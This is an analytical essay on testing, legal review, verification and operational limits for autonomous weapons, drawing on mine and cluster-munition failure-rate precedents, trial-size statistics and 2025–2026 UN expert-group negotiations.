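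The law already requires a narrower comparison. Attackers must choose the feasible means that will cause the least harm to civilians without sacrificing military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if an available human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, be just as likely to succeed and be no more dangerous to its operator. The ICRC agrees that precautions may require an attacker to choose another weapon, such as one that lets a person intervene. On this approach, even a machine that outperforms the average soldier must compare well with the other means available to the commander for that attack, and the attack must still satisfy the other rules.

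### Numerical limits for mines and cluster munitions

States have set numerical limits on failure rates in weapons law before, although for devices that fail to explode or switch off. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, sets such limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. Its technical annex allows no more than 10 per cent of activated mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the full 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves, the back-up may fail in only one in 100 of those.

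This rule is fairly workable because it specifies an event that testers can count. After 30 days a mine has either destroyed itself or it has not, and the result does not depend on who has walked nearby. Under the protocol, however, governments check their own mines, and proving a rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of trials. Parties report each year on matters such as their steps to meet the technical requirements, and consult each other about problems. States could also defer compliance for older mines for up to nine years. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, includes a 2004 declaration by Belarus under that clause.

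The UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* lists 107 parties. The protocol's numerical limits restricted how long a mine could remain dangerous, but they did not protect anyone who stepped on one in the first week. Most states soon decided that the protocol did not go far enough, and in 1997 they agreed a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines altogether.

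Negotiators considered a similar limit for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Some governments wanted the treaty under negotiation in 2007 to exempt bomblets that had self-destruct devices or a failure rate below a maximum such as 1 per cent. Their example was the M85, which had a failure rate under 1 per cent according to most references. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent of the bomblets had failed. They concluded that nobody could accurately check compliance with a maximum failure rate.

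The trials had been misleading partly because testers fired the bomblets at hard ground, where most exploded on impact and never needed their self-destruct devices. Norwegian People's Aid, the mine-clearance organisation that published the study, reports that Norwegian trials of more than 9,300 M85s tested only 35 of the devices, and one in four of those failed. Testing targeting software only on easy pictures would tell an army equally little about how it performs on hard ones.

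Changing the definition could also lower the number. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which left out unarmed duds because they considered them harmless. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* describes testers putting unarmed duds from two types of bomblet into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling. About 24 per cent of the duds exploded. An army could lower a false-engagement rate in much the same way, by leaving out strikes on any vehicle it later described as suspicious.

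Even a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025). The notice also calculates that, at a hypothetical failure rate of 10 per cent, firing 500 single-warhead American missiles would leave 50 duds, while firing 500 of a version that carries 950 bomblets would leave 47,500. For the same reason, a limit on the rate of false engagements does not limit their number unless the number of attacks is also limited.

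The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has no maximum failure rate. It exempts a munition only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. An inspector can check most of this without firing anything. Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, describes a French shell with 63 self-destructing submunitions of 244 grams each, which fails on both number and weight. France withdrew it from service in connection with signing the convention.

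These design criteria proved easier to apply than a percentage, but they do not measure mistaken attacks. The ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions, which find a vehicle on their own after release, as autonomous weapons. The convention can exempt them if they are designed to engage a single object, but it does not specify how often they may engage the wrong one. A good criterion also does not ensure that states join a treaty or stay in it. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (September 2026) counted 112 parties, but Lithuania has left, and the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

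The United States instead set a percentage in a 2008 Pentagon policy, which prohibited the use, after 2018, of cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) calls this requirement "unwaiverable". The Pentagon replaced the policy in November 2017, 13 months before it was due to take full effect. The new policy allowed commanders to use munitions that exceeded the 1 per cent limit in extreme situations, and set no deadline for replacing those munitions. The Pentagon kept 1 per cent as a standard for new purchases but added an alternative, which The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster* describes as a system that disarms or destroys a submunition within 15 minutes.

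In its memorandum, the Pentagon blamed new threats and several years of underinvestment in replacements. In the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, an analyst defended the change as avoiding a "self-imposed capability gap". The 1 per cent rule could work as a purchasing standard, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy a shell that fails its tests. As a limit on use, the rule depended on the army having a replacement by the deadline, and the government that set it could remove it with a memorandum.

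The dud rate also depended on who measured it. In 2023 the Pentagon told reporters that any cluster shells it might send to Ukraine would have dud rates below 2.35 per cent, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid put the rate for the types involved at 20 per cent or more, based on what its teams had found while clearing them elsewhere.

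Outsiders could dispute the Pentagon's dud rate because duds stay in the ground until someone finds them. But a false engagement may leave only a burnt-out truck, with no evidence of why the software classified it as a launcher, and vehicles the software correctly ignored leave no trace. To check the army's false-positive rate, outsiders would need its recordings of both.

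## Testing and legal review before use

A developer's claim that a munition made no false engagements in testing may be based on 20 trials or 20,000. Someone has to work out how strongly the trials support the claim before an army relies on it or a lawyer approves the weapon because of it.

### How many trials a claim needs

A munition that passes every trial doesn't necessarily have an error rate of zero, because even a fairly bad one can get through a short series by luck. If its true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound:

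(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 20 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 14 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and more if any of them fail:

| Failures in the trials | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

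The army should choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the series to 4,700, hoping to see no more. A munition whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two opportunities to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 per cent to nearly 8 per cent.

Developers also object to this kind of test because it can reject a munition that meets the requirement. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would still fail at least once in 3,000 trials about 78 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of no failures, it would need a rate of about 1 in 60,000. A longer series that allows a few failures is fairer but costs more.

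Testing for very rare errors takes an impractical number of trials. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

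### Why real trials prove less

The formula assumes that trials are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose the 3,000 trials are pictures of ordinary vehicles, 100 from each of 30 flights. All the pictures from one flight show the same weather, light and road, so the hundredth adds much less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 3,000 pictures count as about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a series without failures, so they have to assume a value.

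Even independent trials measure performance only in the conditions they sampled. If a tenth of the vehicles in a campaign will be in snow and no trial included snow, the overall error rate could still be about 10 per cent, because the software might get every vehicle in snow wrong. Testing ten kinds of conditions to the same standard takes 30,000 trials. An enemy also looks for conditions the testers left out.

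Software updates cause a different problem, because the trials tested the old version. An army can run the new version on its stored recordings in an afternoon, which is a good reason to keep them. But if the developers have seen those recordings and corrected the mistakes, a better score may show only that the software has been fitted to them. Small increases in the error rate are also hard to detect. If an update raises the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, testers using 3,000 pictures can expect three errors before the update and six after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

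A weapon's components also need to be tested together. Conn (2025) warns that an error in one component can have a domino effect on others, and that this complexity grows with the number of components. A camera that takes slightly blurred pictures might pass its own test, and recognition software might pass when tested on sharp ones, but the two could fail together. Testing is much harder for networked weapons because, as Aurel Sari points out on EJIL: Talk!, it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination of sensors, programs and weapons will carry out an attack. Five sensors, four programs and three munitions can form 60 combinations of one of each, so testing every combination 3,000 times would take 180,000 trials.

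### What each kind of test can show

Simulation is the only affordable way to test thousands of attacks, and the only acceptable way to test attacks that would endanger civilians. Testers can use it to find faults, compare versions and see how results vary. But it can't show that the simulated world resembles the real one in the details the software reacts to. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (March 2026) cautioned that realistic simulations would indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons behave. This seems too strict, because testers can simulate a weapon with random behaviour many times and record the spread of results. The objection is much stronger for software that reacts to details nobody thought to simulate.

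The American research agency DARPA tested AI pilots first in simulation and then in the air. In August 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, but it had perfect information about where its opponent was, which no real aircraft has. From December 2022 DARPA flew AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. It reported 21 test flights and said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

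*Field trials* like these show that software works with real sensors, real air and real delays, but 21 flights are too few to show that it is reliable. Even if all of them had been dogfights with identical software, a clean record would be consistent with a need to intervene on about 13 per cent of flights. In fact, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the series, which was sensible for a research project but means the flights cannot be treated as 21 trials of one system. The flights also tested only how the software flew, and not whether it could tell a lawful target from a civilian one.

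*Deception tests* look for the worst case instead of the average. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. Training the program took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the program. Normal games against strong players, however many, would probably not have revealed KataGo's weakness. Even a deception test can miss a flaw, so a failed attack does not prove that a system has none.

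*Monitoring after deployment* shows how a system performs in real conditions, but by then a mistake may kill someone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in its 2005 report that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties near as many as 60 Patriot units. The batteries therefore had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. Testers would have needed about three million error-free trials to show an error rate below one in a million. But the Board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and more trials would not have helped with a fault that was already known and had not been fixed.

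An army can reduce the danger by first running the software on live sensor data with the weapon disconnected. Analysts then check what the software would have attacked. This tests it on the real mix of vehicles without harming anyone, though the analysts need an independent way to identify each vehicle.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by UNIDIR, catalogues realistic situations in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons. Testers can use it to choose test conditions, and a shared list makes it harder for a developer to test only in easy settings such as an empty desert. To turn the results into an expected error rate, an army still has to estimate how often each situation will occur.

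### The legal weapons review, step by step

Test results are also evidence for the lawyers who carry out the review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. The duty covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, so it applies to governments that buy munitions abroad as well as those that build their own.

The article binds the more than 170 states that are party to the protocol. Whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states is disputed, and Buchan (2026) examines the question. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine told the expert group that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some parties to it have none.

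For the launcher-hunting munition, a review would go roughly as follows:

1. *Is it a new weapon, means or method of warfare?* The munition plainly is. An AI targeting aid is harder to classify, because it does not damage anything itself, but it may change how an army chooses targets so much that it amounts to a new method.
2. *Does a specific treaty ban it?* The answer depends on the state. One that has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions has to check whether a version with several warheads falls under that treaty.
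3. *Is it unlawful by nature?* The lawyers ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is incapable of being directed at a military target or having its effects limited.
4. *Would its expected use be unlawful in some circumstances?* They consider how the army means to use it, not every possible misuse. Here they need the test results, including the false-positive rate and the conditions in which the testers measured it.
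5. *What should the state decide?* It can reject the munition, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

Reviewing a rifle mostly involves the second and third steps, since a soldier will apply the rules on distinction and precautions to each shot. The crew of the munition leaves part of that task to its software, so the fourth step matters far more. If the trials covered only open desert, the lawyers have no basis for approving the munition's use in a city. Buchan argues that a review, properly understood, can help inform commanders how to use complex technologies such as AI lawfully. That is a sensible aim, because a condition set by the review protects nobody if the commander who launches the munition doesn't know about it.

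Unlike a rifle, software that continues to learn may soon differ from the version the lawyers examined, so one review may not be enough. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when a learning tool should trigger a new review. If an army freezes the software before release, each later version is a modification, and the army needs a rule for deciding which modifications require a new review.

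### "Realistic" simulations and "material" changes

The December 2025 draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) called for testing to include "realistic simulations" and for states to review modifications with a "significant impact". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in a January 2026 online consultation pointed out that AI systems receive continuous updates and that the draft framed reviews and testing as recommendations.

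The July draft included testing in realistic and variable operational environments, which the ICRC considered essential to meaningful control. In August the Chair suggested dropping "realistic". He told the United Nations meeting on 2 September that it was unclear what a realistic simulation was, and that earlier changes were meant to avoid turning battlefields into testing grounds. This concern was real, because Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology agency, has invited foreign companies since July 2025 to have their weapons tested at the front.

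Mexico and Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic". Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat because of algorithmic bias and the limits of these systems. It could also accept the ICRC's suggestion to refer to representativeness. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Russia proposed "simulations in the operational environment", which it thought clearer. The United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be enough.

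The British point holds for a gun that a navy can fire repeatedly at target drones. It is weaker for a munition that will search a city, since nobody can run 3,000 live trials there. A simulation may look lifelike but leave out conditions such as snow. "Representative" seems a better word than "realistic", because a reviewer can check it by comparing the vehicles, weather and terrain in the simulation with those the army expects.

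States disagreed partly over whether to mention modifications at all. Russia wanted to delete the clause, arguing that the idea of a legal review already covered modifications. Pakistan replied that reviewing changes matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Ukraine also defended the clause, because a duty to review new weapons might not cover changes to existing ones.

Delegations then had to choose an adjective to describe which changes to a weapon would require review. In March, Stop Killer Robots had asked for "significant" to be deleted because it thought the word too permissive. By September the word under discussion was "substantial", to which Belgium, Mexico and others objected. The United Kingdom proposed "material", a term more familiar to weapons reviewers, so that states would review any change with a material impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and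 engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The Chair used "material" throughout the revised draft he presented to the United Nations (2026) meeting on 3 September.

The British wording has the advantage of depending on what a change does, not how large it is. Programmers could rewrite thousands of lines of a munition's display code without affecting any attack, whereas changing one setting could let the munition pursue any vehicle that resembles the target it lost. But often nobody can tell whether a change is material without testing it. An army would therefore have to repeat its tests after every update and send the weapon back to the lawyers if the results changed by more than an agreed amount, which the draft did not set.

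The text kept changing until the evening of 4 September, so the wording the group adopted may differ from the 3 September draft. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. A few hours before the adoption, legal reviews were in paragraph 37. Türkiye told the United Nations meeting that it read this and other "must" paragraphs as adding no new obligation. The Chair presented the adopted report the following week and said its risk measures applied at various stages of a weapon's life, according to the United Nations transcript.

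### Who does the testing

Armies need people who can design these trials and have no stake in a good result. The US Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 for that purpose. The armed services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons, judges the results and reports to Congress. Those weapons cannot go into full production until it has reported. In December 2024, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

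Five months later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memorandum that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services kept their own testers, so operational testing continued, but fewer people outside the services could now notice that 3,000 trials came from only 30 flights, or that a munition had never been tested in snow.

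The pressure to move quickly has since increased. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and set up a board that could waive requirements not set by law. Thirty days is plenty of time to run a model on stored recordings, but very little to collect new ones, plan a serious attempt to deceive it, investigate the failures and retest a corrected version.

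Cheap munitions may get even less scrutiny, because the rules for major weapons depend largely on cost. A type of small drone can fall below the threshold even if an army buys 100,000 of them with the same software. The director can still choose to oversee smaller programmes. For autonomous weapons, the number of copies would be a better guide than cost to how much testing they need.

### Checking results without seeing the software

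Armies have good reason to keep targeting software secret, because an enemy who knew how it recognised a launcher could disguise one. Before the final report was adopted, Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The drafts only encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily. The United Kingdom thought this could build confidence in the standards other states apply, but a description of a review procedure does not show whether a particular munition passed.

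But outsiders could measure the software's error rate without seeing its source code. They could give the army a set of pictures, let it run the software on its own computers, and compare the answers with the correct labels. Either side could cheat. The army, for example, could tune its software to the pictures if it saw them early, or test a cautious version and then load a different one into its munitions.

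The order of events can prevent the first kind of cheating, and a cryptographic hash helps with the second. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It reveals practically nothing about the file's contents but changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The army would hand over the hash of its software before the inspectors revealed their pictures. The inspectors could later pick munitions at random from a depot and check that the hashes matched. A mismatch would show that the software had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

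The inspectors would still have to trust the equipment that calculates the hash, since a munition could be rigged to display the right one. Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. From 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway developed an "information barrier", a device that measures the radiation from an object and shows inspectors only a green or red light. They designed it together because each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with it. Cryptographers have also found ways to prove that a particular model produced a given set of answers without revealing the model, but the proofs need far more computing than running the model.

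Secrecy causes trouble even when everyone is honest, because the test results are sensitive too. A report that the munition fails in low winter sun would be very useful to an enemy. Inspectors could publish only whether it met an agreed limit across the whole test, but a commander needs to know the pattern of failures, so they might give the army the full results.

None of these methods can show that the pictures resemble conditions in the next war. The inspectors' certificate would cover one version of the software in the conditions they tested, and it would be worth little unless the army used the munition only in those conditions.

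## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

A commander can keep a munition within the conditions it was tested in by deciding before launch what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits don't require her to watch the munition after launch or have a radio link to it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining such limits on the weapon with control of its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and with supervision by a person who can intervene.

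The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of a strike. The ICRC therefore concludes in its position paper of December 2025 that users must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Users can do that only if the number of possible outcomes is small, so the ICRC wants strict limits.

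### The expected number of false engagements

Suppose a commander sends several munitions to search an area for rocket launchers. The number of civilian objects she should expect them to attack by mistake is

expected false engagements = *c* × *A* × *T* × *f*

Here *c* is the number of civilian objects the munitions meet per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres, *T* is the time in hours, and *f* is the chance of a false engagement for each object met, which is roughly the false-positive rate. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number). With *c* at 2 and *f* at 0.001, the results are:

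| Area | Time | Expected false engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 3 hours | 0.06 | 6% |
| 10 km² | 24 hours | 0.48 | 38% |
| 100 km² | 3 hours | 0.6 | 45% |
| 100 km² | 24 hours | 4.8 | 99% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. A commander who would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of a false engagement could search about five "square-kilometre-hours", such as ten square kilometres for half an hour or one square kilometre for five hours.

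She can also reduce *c*. If her troops close the road through the valley, so that the munitions meet only 0.05 civilian objects per square kilometre per hour, a ten-minute search of 10 km² has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of a false engagement. But closing the road does not change the status of anyone who stays behind, so a farmer who ignores the warning is still a civilian.

A cap on attacks limits how many wrong targets can be destroyed, even if every number in the formula is wrong. Suppose snow raises *f* from 0.001 to 0.05. The expected number in the first row rises from 0.06 to 3, but a commander who released only two munitions, with one warhead each, cannot destroy more than two wrong vehicles. The cap does little to make any particular strike more likely to hit the right target. In the last row, the munitions would make a mistake about once every five hours. If they came across a real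 launcher only once every twenty hours, a single permitted strike would be four times as likely to hit a civilian object as a launcher.

The formula depends on several assumptions that may not hold:

- *The traffic matches the estimate.* A road with two vehicles an hour at 3 a.m. may have forty at noon, or hundreds if people start fleeing a nearby town.
- *The munitions search the whole area all the time.* If one slow munition covers only part of it, adding more area does not add more encounters, although it does make the place of the strike harder to foresee.
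- *Each object counts once.* A munition may pass the same parked truck twenty times. If its mistakes depend on glare or angle, each pass is a new chance to err, and twenty passes at 0.001 add up to nearly 2 per cent.
- *Mistakes are independent.* If they are not, as with the munitions that all fail in low winter sun, the expected number stays the same but the false engagements come in clusters.

The formula also leaves out people standing near a real launcher, whose deaths are a matter of proportionality.

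It is unclear what chance of a mistake the ICRC would accept. Its position paper requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with IHL. Read literally, that would rule out even the 6 per cent chance in the first row, and probably most artillery. The paper also refers to reasonably foreseeable changes of circumstances, which suggests the more workable test of whether the commander has dealt with each kind of wrong strike she could foresee, such as one on the bus that stops in the valley every morning. Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack, and a commander could use the formula as part of her evidence for that.

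### Building in the limits

Engineers can put most of these limits in a small program between the recognition software and the fuze. It checks the time, the position and the number of strikes so far, and blocks the firing signal if any of these is outside its limit. Engineers can test a program this small almost completely, which nobody can do with a large image-recognition model. So the limits can hold even when the recognition software is badly wrong, as long as the program's sensors work.

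Unlike limits on area, time and number of attacks, a limit on the *type of target* has to be applied by the recognition software itself. A target profile works best when hardly anything civilian looks like the target. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that older autonomous weapons have simple, fixed profiles, such as projectiles in the sky, so an operator can understand what might set them off. Newer ones use more complex target recognition and move around more. A limit on target type fails if the profile is too broad, if the crew loads the wrong one, or if a civilian object fits it. An enemy can also make decoys that fit the profile, which wastes munitions and may draw them towards places where civilians live.

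To limit the *area*, the crew stores a boundary on the munition's map. The munition compares its position with the boundary and may not attack outside it. The boundary has to apply to the target's position as well as the munition's, because a munition flying just inside the boundary can have a camera that sees a village several kilometres outside it. Planners also need to leave a margin for the blast.

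Satellite navigation is usually the weak point of an area limit. An enemy who broadcasts false signals can make a munition calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is over a town. Inertial sensors, which track movement without outside signals, are immune to this, but their position estimates drift. A good aircraft unit drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, and cheap ones are much worse. An area limit that is tight in the first ten minutes may therefore be very loose after six hours. A cautious design would shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows, and disarm the munition once its sensors could no longer establish that it was inside.

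A limit on *duration* needs only a timer, and it can stop a munition from acting on outdated information. But a timer that starts at launch may leave out the time since anyone last observed the area. If troops last saw it six hours before launch, a munition that flies for ten minutes before striking relies on information more than six hours old. It would be better to limit the time between the last good look at the area and the last possible attack. An army could also get round a ten-minute limit by launching 144 munitions one after another to cover a whole day, so the limit does little unless someone reassesses the area before each launch.

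The *number of attacks* is easy to limit for a munition with one warhead. For a group, the commander can launch no more munitions than the number of strikes she is willing to allow. The limit is harder to enforce if an army wants forty munitions searching but only ten strikes. The munitions must then keep a shared count, and jamming could leave several of them with counts that each show one strike remaining. The army can avoid this by arming only ten munitions before launch and using the other thirty just to search. A rule should limit strikes rather than "attacks", since one "attack" could include strikes by all forty munitions. Even then, the cap does not limit how many people die in each strike, which depends partly on the size of the warhead.

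*Self-deactivation* deals with munitions that find nothing or fail to explode. In mine law, a self-destruct device blows the munition up, self-neutralisation makes it unable to fire, and self-deactivation disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently. Blowing up in mid-air is dangerous over houses, so it might be safer for a munition searching near a village to disarm itself and come down in a chosen field. The M85 bomblets used in Lebanon show why these devices need testing before anyone relies on them. Combining a timer with a battery that runs down is safer than using either alone.

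The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS accepted the ability to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" one of these mechanisms, so either was enough. A munition with no radio link could therefore comply with just a timer. That seems reasonable for a ten-minute flight, but the same wording would let an army set the timer for two days and have no other way to stop the weapon.

The last limit stops a munition from *changing its mission parameters* without a person's approval. Without it, software that found no launchers in the valley might extend the search or accept weaker matches. Engineers can store the parameters in a digitally signed file, so that the munition cannot fly unless an authorised person has signed the file. This does not help if the signed file is too permissive, for example if it allows the munition to attack any vehicle within 200 kilometres until its fuel runs out.

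Shortly before the expert group adopted the 2026 elements, Türkiye stated for the record at the United Nations meeting that this limit, by then in paragraph 36(d), does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". For navigation this is harmless as long as a detour cannot take the munition outside its area. Few would object to self-protection that means dodging a missile, but it is more troubling if it means striking whatever threatens the munition, because the crew has then authorised a second class of targets that may be much wider than the first.

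The general idea of operational limits was not new or very controversial. The Chair told the United Nations meeting on 3 September that paragraph 37 of his revised draft was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report. That report said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. Governments found it much harder to agree on limits that would apply everywhere, whatever the commander thought of the circumstances.

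### A ban on targeting people

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the expert group to prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) also cites the mine ban as a precedent.

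The comparison with mines is close. A Claymore is a small device that sprays steel balls in one direction. Under the 1997 treaty, a soldier may set one off by remote command when he sees enemy troops in front of it, but may not connect it to a tripwire, even though the wounds would be the same. The ICRC's proposal would similarly let armies attack soldiers with weapons that a person aims. It would also permit an autonomous attack on a tank with a crew inside, because the tank, not the crew, triggers the weapon.

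Some cases would still be hard to classify. A motorcycle is an object, but a sensor set to detect one being ridden is arguably detecting a person. An army might also load the profile of a machine gun and claim to be targeting equipment, even when a soldier was carrying the gun. The ICRC's reference to a weapon "designed or used" to be triggered by people would probably cover that, since a person has to be there for the profile to match.

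The ICRC's main reason is that it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of attacking people protected by law, namely civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that police and border forces would adopt the weapons. Human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a sensor cannot determine whether an arrest or a warning would have been enough. Finally, the ICRC expects that governments, armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify the weapons and use them to commit abuses.

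The campaign group Article 36 (2025) listed the November 2024 draft's failure to address anti-personnel systems as a major gap, partly because biased designs could endanger particular groups. Stop Killer Robots told the United Nations (2026) meeting on 2 September that a ban on targeting people must be part of the response to algorithmic bias. Better data might reduce some of this bias, but it would not enable a system to determine from camera images whether a young man near a launcher is a soldier or a civilian who lives nearby.

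There is also a moral objection to autonomous weapons that does not depend on error rates. In a survey cited in the Stop Killer Robots note, the most common reason people gave for opposing them was that machines should not be allowed to kill. This does not obviously support a ban limited to anti-personnel weapons, because a weapon that destroys a tank also kills the crew. A supporter of the ban can reply that software which sorts people into those to kill and those to spare treats them as objects in a way that software for recognising tanks does not.

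Armed forces have serious objections to the ban. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets under IHL, which generally allows attacks on them even when they are asleep or retreating, so the ban would forbid something the law now permits. Infantry also do much of the fighting, so if jamming cuts the link between pilots and their drones, an army whose drones cannot find enemy soldiers by themselves may lose to one whose drones can. Similar concerns have weakened support for the mine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia.

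The need for speed is a weaker objection to a ban on targeting people. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) points out that people cannot react fast enough to defend vehicles from anti-tank rockets, so armies have fitted automatic systems that shoot the rockets down. The ban would still allow these systems because they target rockets, even though they might hurt someone nearby.

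The best case for an exception is probably a guarded strip of land where no civilian may go, such as the zone between North and South Korea. With hardly any civilians present, *c* in the formula would be close to zero. But keeping civilians out does not protect soldiers who want to give up, and a target profile is a poor way to recognise a surrender. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border to defect while his own side shot at him. A gun that fired at any human shape coming south might have killed him. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, surrendered to a drone by gesturing at its camera, and its pilot guided him to Ukrainian lines.

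These cases make the ban persuasive as a response to the limits of present sensors, though militaries would lose real capability. The ban would not be enough by itself, since it would not stop a munition from mistaking a bus for a launcher. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for the ban but stresses that it leaves many other concerns about autonomous weapons unaddressed.

### Objects that are military by nature

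The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. Additional Protocol I recognises four ways an object can be a military objective. A tank is one by its *nature*. A hill or bridge can be one because of its *location*, a school because soldiers *use* it as a headquarters, and a half-built hotel because the army intends to put troops there, which the protocol calls its *purpose*. In each case, attacking the object must also offer a definite military advantage.

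Tanks and similar objects are military by nature. Any other target can lose its military status without changing its appearance, as a bus does if it carries soldiers for only part of the day. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature removes most of this risk, though the ICRC claims only that the risk becomes significantly lower. Its position paper also says that armies typically already use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

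If armies already behave this way, the restriction would mainly affect what they want to do next. The same paper reports a trend towards loosening these constraints. Soldiers in Ukraine often travel in ordinary cars, vans and motorcycles, partly because drones target armoured vehicles. An army that could use autonomous weapons only against armour would give its enemy another reason to switch to civilian vehicles, which would put civilians in greater danger.

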